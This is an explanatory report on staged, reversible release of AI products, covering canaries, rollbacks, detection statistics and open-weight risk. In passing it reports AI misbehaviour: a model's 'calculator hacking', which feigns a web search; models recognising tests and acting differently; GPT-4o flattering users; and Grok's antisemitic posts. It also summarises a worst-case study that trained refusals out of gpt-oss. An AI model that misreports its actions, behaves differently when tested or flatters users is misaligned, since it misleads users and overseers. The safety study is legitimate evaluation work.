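# Staged and reversible release of AI products according to risk

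## What it means to release an AI product

A company releases an AI product when it makes a model, a product or a single feature usable by people outside the team that built it. A release can be as small as letting another department try a new chatbot, or as large as posting a model's files on the internet for anyone to copy. Staged release means widening access in steps and deciding at each step whether to continue. Reversible release means keeping the ability to undo a step. Both ideas come from ordinary software, but applying them to AI takes some care because what users think of as "the AI" consists of several parts that a developer can release, change or withdraw separately.

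### The model and what surrounds it

The central part of an AI product is the model, a very large set of numbers (called weights, or parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. To make a product, a company adds what the model lacks, such as a web page, user accounts and a way to look things up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and other software. OpenAI can therefore put a new model behind ChatGPT without changing the chat window, or let another firm build a customer-service bot on GPT-5 under a different name.

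A feature is one thing that a product lets people do. On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, inside its Meta AI chatbot, with a feature for making pictures from public Instagram accounts. Within days, Meta dropped that feature after privacy complaints, some from a Hollywood union, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

The settings around the model are the least visible part of the product. They include the system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation), the tools the model may use, the filters that block certain requests or answers, and defaults such as how long the model reasons before it replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to three changes to such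 settings. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut long waits. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. The changes did not affect developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface.

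Changing a product's settings can do more harm than annoying programmers. Late on 7 July 2025, an update at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave discarded instructions to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. One was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to a company statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

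One model can also become two products. In June 2026 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 users. It also planned a version for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on.

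It is not obvious how large a change must be to deserve the care of a new release. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, advises developers to review a model again when an update greatly expands what it can do, for instance by adding video to a text-only model. The trouble with Grok came from a few lines in a system prompt, a change far below that threshold.

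### From internal use to open weights

A developer with something to release can choose among roughly six degrees of exposure.

| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | Everything, including whether outsiders know that the model exists |
| A handful of testers | Outside researchers or partners under contract | The choice of each tester and the terms of use |
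| Vetted customers | Organisations that the developer has approved | Who gets in, which safeguards apply to whom, monitoring, cutting off access |
| Paid interface for developers (an API) | Programmers who build their own products on the model | Limits on use, logs, closing accounts, but not the design of those products |
| General availability | Any eligible customer | Filters, settings and the model version, but no longer the choice of each user |
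| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run the files | The licence terms and whatever the developer publishes next |

Whether a product is open to a few vetted customers or to everyone, the model normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users only send requests to it. Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named this arrangement structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea, the developer offers capabilities through an interface it controls, and can therefore enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. But as access widens, the developer knows less about its users. It can telephone a few dozen vetted customers, but has to rely on filters and statistics when it serves millions of strangers.

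Exposure depends on what users can do with a model as well as how many people use it. An API may reach fewer people than a free chatbot, but those people can automate their requests and build on the answers. Some can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fine-tuning as a separate level of access, between ordinary API access and downloadable weights. A developer can offer the chatbot to everyone without offering fine-tuning.

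Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model, because nobody can recall the copies. Users benefit because they can inspect the model, adapt it and keep their data on their own systems. They can also alter its safeguards directly, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of open release. Commey's main argument is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one, and those other ways are getting faster. In February 2026 the Safety Report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. By August the UK's AI institute had found a gap of four to seven months on the narrower measure of cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

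Developers also stage releases for reasons unrelated to danger. API customers got full access to Fable 5 on its first day. Subscribers got it at no extra cost for about two weeks. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them for use until it had enough computing capacity to include the model in their plans again.

### GPT-2 and the origin of "staged release"

Software companies released changes in stages long before anyone applied the idea to language models. They gave a change to a small share of users, watched for faults and widened the share if none appeared. OpenAI similarly released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but it released a larger version of the model at each stage.

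OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and could write a page of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI withheld it and released a version with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was the right one. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for a discussion.

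Some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was a smart precaution and others thought it a publicity stunt, MIT Technology Review reported that August. The magazine also noted that OpenAI had begun to speak of "staged release" only in May, when it revised that decision. In its May update, OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version and defined staged release as releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study each one and judge its effects before the next came out. Meanwhile it shared the larger versions with outside partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, names four of them: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute. Partners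 received the model under a non-commercial agreement, generated text from it through a secure interface, or did both.

The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had also learned from Cornell researchers that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change the plan. This condition was vague, but it made the release depend on evidence as well as a schedule.

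Nothing happened to stop the release, and OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November. Readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. But the Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. Other organisations had released larger models since August, but OpenAI finished the sequence anyway to give the field one complete test case of staged release.

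It is hard to say how much the nine months achieved. OpenAI looked for misuse mainly in public forums, and Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues concede that states and sophisticated criminals could have escaped notice. Even a true absence of misuse would be equally consistent with the pauses having given people time to prepare and with the model never having been very dangerous. The research that partners did in the meantime is a more solid result. Outsiders did not have to follow OpenAI's schedule. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could, while a student in Munich who had also replicated GPT-2 decided against publishing. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues concluded that staging mostly affects people with low or moderate skill and resources.

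*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, raised the concern that outside auditors might seem to risk their early access if they shared unflattering outputs. It suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

The term's meaning has since shifted. *Staged release*, a post on an AI safety forum, says the term has no precise meaning for models available only through an API, beyond starting with a limited release and using that period to find and fix problems. A developer might start with a weaker model, fewer users, or fine-tuning switched off. The post suggests that this adds little while each new model is only slightly better than the last, but will probably matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic said that models of the Mythos class "have reached a threshold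 where they present significant risks", which suggests that this situation is becoming the norm.

### Solaiman's gradient

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. There Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gave the first systematic account of the options, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. The gradient has six levels:

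1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged
3. hosted, where users type something in and see what comes out
4. cloud or API access
5. downloadable
6. fully open, with the training data and code as well as the weights

The more open a release is, the more outsiders can audit and research the system, and the more widely power over the technology spreads. A more closed release makes risks easier for the developer to control and lets a few rich companies accumulate influence. An API sits in the middle, because the developer can track what users do and cap how much they generate. Outsiders can still use an API to learn about the models behind it. The research collective EleutherAI, for example, worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API.

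Solaiman treats gating, or limiting access to selected users, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works poorly for downloads because researchers share files with one another. Solaiman also finds that language model releases became more closed in the years after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies, while most models under six billion parameters stayed close to fully open.

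The "gradual or staged" entry fits awkwardly because it describes a change in access over time, while the other five each describe a level of access. Solaiman puts GPT-2 in this category because of how OpenAI first released it, but notes that the same model might now count as downloadable. The list of access levels in the 2026 Safety Report has no such entry. Developers also don't fully control how a model moves along the gradient. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

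The gradient describes what a developer makes available, which can differ a good deal from what people can use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines required at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000 excluding servers. A well-designed chat page, by contrast, lets people with no technical skill, including those who mean harm, use a closed model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes a different objection, that Solaiman and Shevlane both describe choices a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead.

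Wherever a release falls on the gradient, its developer has decided, sometimes without much thought, how fast to move, who gets access first, and how to reverse the release. OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months and gave four research partners early access, but it could not take back any model size it had already published. At each stage, it could only withhold the next size. Anthropic could restore Claude Code's old settings with an update, but the three changes still stayed in place for 34, 15 and 4 days. It tried clearer on-screen notices before reversing the lower reasoning default, and it took more than a week to find the bug.

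## Staged rollouts and what each stage can detect

A staged rollout of a new version usually starts with the cheapest and safest checks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, gives a typical order: tests on stored cases, stress tests in a simulator, a replay in a digital copy of the real system, a shadow run beside the system in use, a small live release, and full release once the operators have tested their monitoring and rollback. Companies can easily skip these final tests, since problems with a rollback procedure tend to go unnoticed until someone tries it.

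How much a stage can detect depends on how closely its conditions resemble real use and how many uses it covers. Offline tests usually do poorly on both counts but harm nobody. Full release does well on both but exposes every user to any fault.

### Tests before any user sees the new version

In an offline test, the developer runs the new version on a fixed set of questions or tasks and compares its scores with the old version's. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a paper on how AI changes the software development lifecycle, describes the pass mark formally. The developer picks the test cases, several measures such as accuracy, delay or toxicity, and a limit for each measure. A version passes if it stays within every limit. Because the cases are only a sample, a version that is outside the limits can still pass. In a sound test, the developer sets the highest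 acceptable chance of this error in advance. Software can enforce the test by blocking the release of any version that fails.

The limits cover only what somebody thought to measure. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found that the length limit had reduced performance.

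Test questions also tend to be recognisable as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had one of OpenAI's models sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with a customer.

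One pre-release simulation takes the openings of real conversations with an older model, strips out identifying details, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply contains misbehaviour. It was tested on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the real rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the types of forbidden content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

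The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model worked about as well overall. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

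In a shadow run, the company copies each live request to the new version while the old one keeps answering, and stores the new version's outputs without showing them to users. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk features in clinical and research software, where a full randomised trial may not be feasible. Staff can check accuracy and safety on questions that nobody anticipated, at no risk to patients. If the new version's answers look worse, the company doesn't move to the next stage and has nothing to roll back. Software can flag differences between the two versions' answers, but a person often has to judge which answer is better.

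In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shadow run adds to isolated tests. They repeatedly upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm, deliberately including some faulty upgrades, and put each upgrade through isolated tests and then a shadow run. The shadow run revealed 40% of the faults detected at these two stages. The isolated tests never revealed one kind of fault, a tendency to keep retrying an action, because it appeared only under live timing. The share would probably differ for a chatbot, but isolated tests would miss faults for a similar reason.

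Shadow runs work worst for products that take actions. If the shadow copy of an assistant sends real emails or places real orders, customers get duplicates. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers, describes a subtler problem. If the two versions share a cache (a store of recent results), the copied traffic makes results more likely to be there already, which makes speed measurements useless. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues avoided live systems by having another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original transcript, a matching copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. When a model was then asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it was right only about half the time.

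Neither a replay nor a shadow run can show how people respond to the new version, because users see only the old version's replies. Their later behavior therefore can't reveal whether the new version would flatter them or talk them into something.

### From the canary to full release

Users usually first see the new version's answers in a canary release. Google treats this as an experiment in which a small share of traffic gets the change for a limited time and engineers compare it with the rest, the control. If a faulty version fails on 20% of its requests but gets only 5% of traffic, it causes 1% of all requests to fail. This low rate limits the harm to users but is easy to mistake for noise, so the company has to record results for each version separately.

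Comparing this week's figures with last week's is a poor substitute, because people use the product differently from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI was adjusting system prompts.

Companies often use a feature flag to choose which users get a change. Engineers install the new code everywhere with the flag off, then turn the flag on for some users. They can turn it off again without installing anything. For an AI product, the flag might select a model, a system prompt or a tool.

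The size of a stage affects what a company can usefully measure. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, which describes Spotify's own rollout product, says that a canary lasting a few hours to a day can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. Detecting subtler changes requires later stages of 10%, 50% and 100%. AI products also need measures of quality. For a change to a prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving the new wording to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while watching delays, errors and user feedback. The company should roll back immediately if users become less satisfied or fewer answers meet fixed requirements, such as a valid format. Google advises choosing at most about a dozen measures, because each needs its own limit. If the measures are noisy or the limits too strict, repeated false alarms lead engineers to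 ignore the canary or switch it off.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes that companies' AI systems send about 10% of live traffic to a new version and automatically return it to the old one if scores get worse. This catches fixes that do well on a curated test set but badly on unusual real documents. Google lists pausing the rollout and calling a person as alternatives to immediate rollback. Automatic triggers suit failures that a computer can count. People have to decide when the numbers conflict or don't capture the problem, as OpenAI's staff did in April 2025 when they rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

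It is hard to say how much harm canaries prevent. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports that the navigation company Waze estimated they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, but this is Waze's own figure and covers ordinary software. Canaries also delay improvements, because most users stay on the old version while one runs, even if the new version is better. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that retrains a prediction model as its data change and puts every new version through a two-stage canary. When retraining required very few resources, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, gave better results on 11 of 13 data streams. However, the study's score counted every wrong prediction as equally bad, and a canary is most useful where a few mistakes are far worse than the rest.

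Widening a release gradually can also reduce harm directly, by giving other parts of the system time to adapt. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta removes unwanted inputs from the models that rank ads. Dropping an input all at once makes the predictions worse, so Meta withholds it from a growing share of requests, usually 1–10% more each day. The models train continually on fresh data and learn to do without the input. In tests, this avoided 50–55% of the loss from abrupt removal. Software can pause or reverse the process when a measure crosses a limit, and operators can reverse it by hand.

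Monitoring has to continue after full release because a small fault can grow. On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, and in the worst hour on 31 August the error affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

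Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company used canary groups, but its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from single mistakes. Two other bugs arrived in late August, so users' complaints did not suggest a single cause, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

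Overlapping changes hid a fault again in spring 2026, when two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. The bug had already passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. Google advises running only one canary at a time, partly to avoid this kind of confusion. For any change that might make Claude less intelligent, Anthropic has since promised a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change stays at one stage for a while before going further.

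### Why AI products are harder to roll back

A company can often roll back ordinary software by directing traffic to the old program. Databases complicate this, and AI products have even more parts that must match. Alenezi lists six: the code, the data, the definitions of any inputs computed from the data, the model's weights, the prompt, and the environment everything runs in. Restoring the product's earlier behaviour means restoring all six together.

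Suppose a company gives its customer-service bot a new model, a prompt written for that model, and a new index for searching the company's documents. Many such indexes use a separate search model to turn each document into a list of numbers, which the bot compares with the numbers for the customer's question to find documents. If engineers restore the old search model but keep the new index, the bot compares numbers from two different models and finds the wrong documents. The old prompt, if restored, may also mention tools that no longer exist.

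Changes to the software that runs a model can cause problems even when the model's weights stay the same. In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each word of Claude's answers and removed a workaround from the previous December. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the software that prepares the code for Google's AI chips. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems with Opus 3 too. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it had been unable to reproduce the bug there.

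Stored memory is even harder to roll back. An assistant with long-term memory writes down facts about its user and reads them in later sessions. If a faulty version records wrong facts for a week, the old version will read and act on them once it is restored. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that common tools undo too little. Google's kit for building agents can rewind a single session, but it doesn't restore what the agent has stored about the user across sessions, or anything in outside systems. A Google cloud service can restore earlier versions of individual memories, but not the whole memory to a consistent earlier state.

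ChronoMem saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory every time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary words to go back, and the system searches short descriptions of past changes to find the right snapshot. From then on, the agent reads only that snapshot. In tests on long conversations, agents with ChronoMem were better than agents that relied on prompts or search alone at answering as if the later events had never happened. However, a user who goes back a week also loses everything the agent correctly learned during that week.

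ChronoMem isn't designed to undo what the agent has done in outside systems. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's action can follow the intended workflow and still disclose private data or make an irreversible change. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which actions need permission.

There is little evidence on how often AI rollbacks work. In a robot simulation, Qin and colleagues disturbed upgraded skills with noisy sensors, slower motors and unfamiliar conditions. Rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts. Before activating each upgrade, their system checked that the robot could recover if the upgrade failed. They calculated that without this check, the success rate would have fallen to 58%.

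After a rollback, a company also has to decide when to try again. Sadeghian and colleagues' system bases this decision on the cause of the rollback. If the incoming data were corrupt, the system waits until the data recover or a long time limit expires, because a model retrained on corrupt data would learn the errors. If the new model performed badly, the system can retrain sooner in an emergency. It can detect corrupt inputs immediately, but whether predictions were right may not be clear until much later. A bank, for instance, may wait months to find out whether a borrower repays. In the main test with corrupted data, the system did worse than ones that simply retrained.

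Sometimes a perfect rollback doesn't restore the old quality. Alenezi notes that a system can drift outside its limits even if nobody changes it, because the world no longer resembles its training data.

### How many conversations it takes to see a harm

A stage that ends without any sign of harm gives limited reassurance. If each conversation has probability p of causing the harm, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n conversations with no harm, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 harmless conversations, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

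A company can use the same rule to work out how large a stage must be. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the stage needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance that the harm occurs at least once. If users and monitors recognise only a fifth of cases, the stage needs 1.5 million conversations for the same chance that they recognise at least one.

The table applies this to a service with 50 million conversations a day, where a 1% stage covers 500,000 a day.

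| Rate of the harm | Conversations for a 95% chance of one case | Time this takes at 1% | Time if only a fifth of cases are recognised | Cases per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.4 hours | 7 hours | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 14 hours | 3 days | 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 days | 30 days | 50 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 60 days | 300 days | 5 |

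The 1-in-100,000 harm therefore appears within a day at the 1% stage. But a week at that stage covers only 3.5 million conversations, which gives about a 30% chance of detecting a harm that occurs once in 10 million. After full release, that harm would happen about five times a day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their simulations, and suggest including more conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rate for the biased sample.

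Small companies need longer stages. With 100,000 conversations a day, a 1% stage would take 300 days to reach 300,000 conversations. The arithmetic is also optimistic because it treats conversations as independent. 300,000 conversations with 10,000 enthusiasts provide less information than the same number with different people, especially about harms that depend on the user, such as harm to someone in a mental health crisis.

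Most harms already occur with the old version, so the company often needs to detect an increase. Suppose the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling (80% power). With rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of conversations in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

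where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This gives roughly 235,000 conversations with each version, about eight times as many as it takes to see the harm once. The large service collects them in half a day if it compares two groups of 1% each. If the rate rises by only a tenth, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, each group needs over 16 million conversations, which would take more than a month.

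### Why repeated looks need sequential tests

That calculation assumes the company checks the results only once, after collecting all the data. But engineers usually check repeatedly so they can stop a bad release early, and each check is another chance for random variation to look like a problem. With five evenly spaced checks, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about 14% of the time, and with ten checks about 19%. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix were repeatedly applying tests designed to be used once.

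A sequential test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often a team checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops such tests for counts of events, like crashes in a canary release. In a simplified form of the test, a team gives the old and new versions equal traffic and logs each harmful conversation. If both versions are equally safe, the next entry in the log is equally likely to come from either. If the new version produces harmful conversations twice as often, about two-thirds of the entries will come from it.

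The company starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 4/3 for each entry from the new version, and multiplies it by 2/3 for each entry from the old one. If the versions are equally safe, the two factors average 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the score after every entry and roll back as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

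If the new version is twice as harmful, the score reaches 20 after about 55 entries on average. At rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, that takes roughly 185,000 conversations with each version. A larger increase in harm ends the test sooner. If the new version is ten times as harmful, the test needs only about 14 entries, or roughly 13,000 conversations with each version.

If nothing is wrong, the score will probably never reach 20, so the company also needs a rule for ending the test. Lindon and colleagues add a rule that stops the test once any remaining difference is too small to matter. Their method compares whole distributions as well as averages. A new version of Netflix could leave the average wait for a film unchanged while making the longest waits longer, which would hurt people with slow connections most.

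The same mistake can happen inside an AI product that writes several candidate answers and checks each one before showing it to the user. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) shows that repeatedly applying an ordinary statistical threshold does not control the risk of a wrong answer, and uses sequential tests there too.

### Harms that a small stage cannot show

A stage can only reveal harms that become visible before it ends. Someone who grows dependent on a companion chatbot over six months will look like a satisfied user in the first 48 hours. A programmer may accept insecure code that nobody exploits for a year. Keeping a small group on the old version after full release would give the company a comparison for detecting such slow effects, but most users would already have the new version.

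A canary release can miss attackers because they are rare and because they may wait. If a service has 50 users with the skill and the wish to do serious damage, there is about a 60% chance that a random 1% of users includes none of them. Someone who finds a weakness during the canary also has good reason to keep quiet until the company has released the new version to everyone.

People who don't use the product, such as those shown in faked pictures or targeted by fraudulent emails, can't complain through its feedback button and appear in neither group of the experiment. Harm to them can also spoil the comparison between the groups. If users of the new version send more spam, the spam reaches users of both versions equally, and the difference between the groups disappears. Google warns that a bad canary can affect the control in this way, and advises checking each measure against a fixed standard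 as well as against the other group.

Other effects appear only at scale. Google notes that performance faults typically show up only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour may miss them. Social effects can depend on scale even more. Suppose 1% of job applicants have a tool that writes excellent cover letters. They get more interviews because the other 99% don't have it, and the canary looks like a success. Once every applicant has the tool, employers receive equally polished letters and stop relying on them, so the benefit the company measured disappears.

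## Reversibility: what can be undone and what cannot

A developer that calls a release reversible usually means that its engineers can restore the previous version. The word can also mean that the developer can cut off access to the product, that somebody can repair the harm it has done, or that the people and organisations using it could manage without it. A release may be reversible in one sense but not in another. For example, xAI disabled Grok in July 2025, but people had already read its posts.

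### Four senses of "reversible"

Rolling back a change means making the product behave as it did before. The developer controls most of the parts that have to match the old version.

The developer of a hosted model can cut off all access to it after release by closing accounts or switching off servers. This works even for a product's first release, when there is no earlier version to restore.

Repairing the harm means returning people to roughly the position they would have been in without it. This often depends on others, such as a bank or a court. Sometimes the most anyone can do is pay compensation, which leaves the harm in place.

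Users can do without a product if they can go back to their old methods or switch to a substitute without undue hardship. This usually gets harder the longer the product has worked well. Some users also grow attached to a particular model and miss it even when its replacement is better.

| Case | Restore the old version? | Cut off access? | Repair the harm? | Do without the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
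| Downloaded weights | Only in the developer's own products | No | Depends on what people do with their copies | Users never have to, because their copies keep working |
| An agent that has sent money or deleted files | Yes | Yes | Only if the recipient or bank returns the money, or a backup exists | Usually |
| A software flaw that a model has disclosed | Yes | Yes, but people who know of the flaw still know | Partly, by fixing the software | Yes |
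| A hospital that depends on a tool | Yes, if the old version still fits the hospital's systems | Yes, but doing so may hurt patients | Depends on the injury | Only if staff have kept up their skills |

### Open weights and OpenAI's postponement in 2025

In July 2025, days before OpenAI planned to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company needed more time for safety tests and did not know how much. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, as saying "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI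 launches its first open model in years*.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers could train the published model to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. The company therefore had to test both the model it was publishing and what other people could turn it into.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with the larger model. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while keeping the model's general abilities. They also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and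 in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's most effective methods.

The biology copy beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. o3 was below the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the biology copy did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered copies did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and the company went ahead with the release.

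Because OpenAI could do so little after release, it also adjusted its standard, giving more weight than in earlier releases to how much the model would add to what people could already get. Wallace and colleagues found that it might add a little in biology. They had not given the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated the difference, which is an error on the side of caution.

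The method has two other problems that are harder to dismiss. A test in August 2025 could use only the training methods and tools available then, but people will still have the weights when better methods and tools exist. And if developers compare each new open model with the ones already published, every release raises the baseline for the next. Small increases in risk could then add up to a large one without any release failing the test.

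Before taking the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights, a developer can learn more by first offering the model through its own servers. It would see how people use the model while it can still cut off their access. However, it would learn little about what they might do after removing the safeguards.

### Actions, disclosed flaws and dependence

Suppose a faulty update makes a bookkeeping agent pay 300 invoices twice and delete a folder of contracts. Engineers may restore the earlier version within minutes, but as Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, rollback restores an agent's configuration and cannot undo its irreversible external actions. The company can recover the money if the recipients cooperate or the bank can still stop the transfers, and it can recover the contracts if somebody kept a backup.

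Lonkar's proposed system therefore requires updates to pass certain checks before a canary release, such as limits on which tools the agent may use and human approval where required. A high performance score cannot make up for failing one of these checks. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but has not tried the system on a real agent. A simpler protection is delay. If deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days and payments wait overnight in a queue, the company has some time to undo the agent's actions.

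Information is harder to take back than money. If a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software and explains it to a user, the developer can close the user's account, but the user still knows about the flaw. The remedy is to fix the software and have every organisation that runs it install the fix. The harm depends heavily on who learns of the flaw first. If the software's maker hears of it a month before any attacker does, the disclosure may do more good than harm. Rolling back the model prevents further discoveries but does not change the effects of this one.

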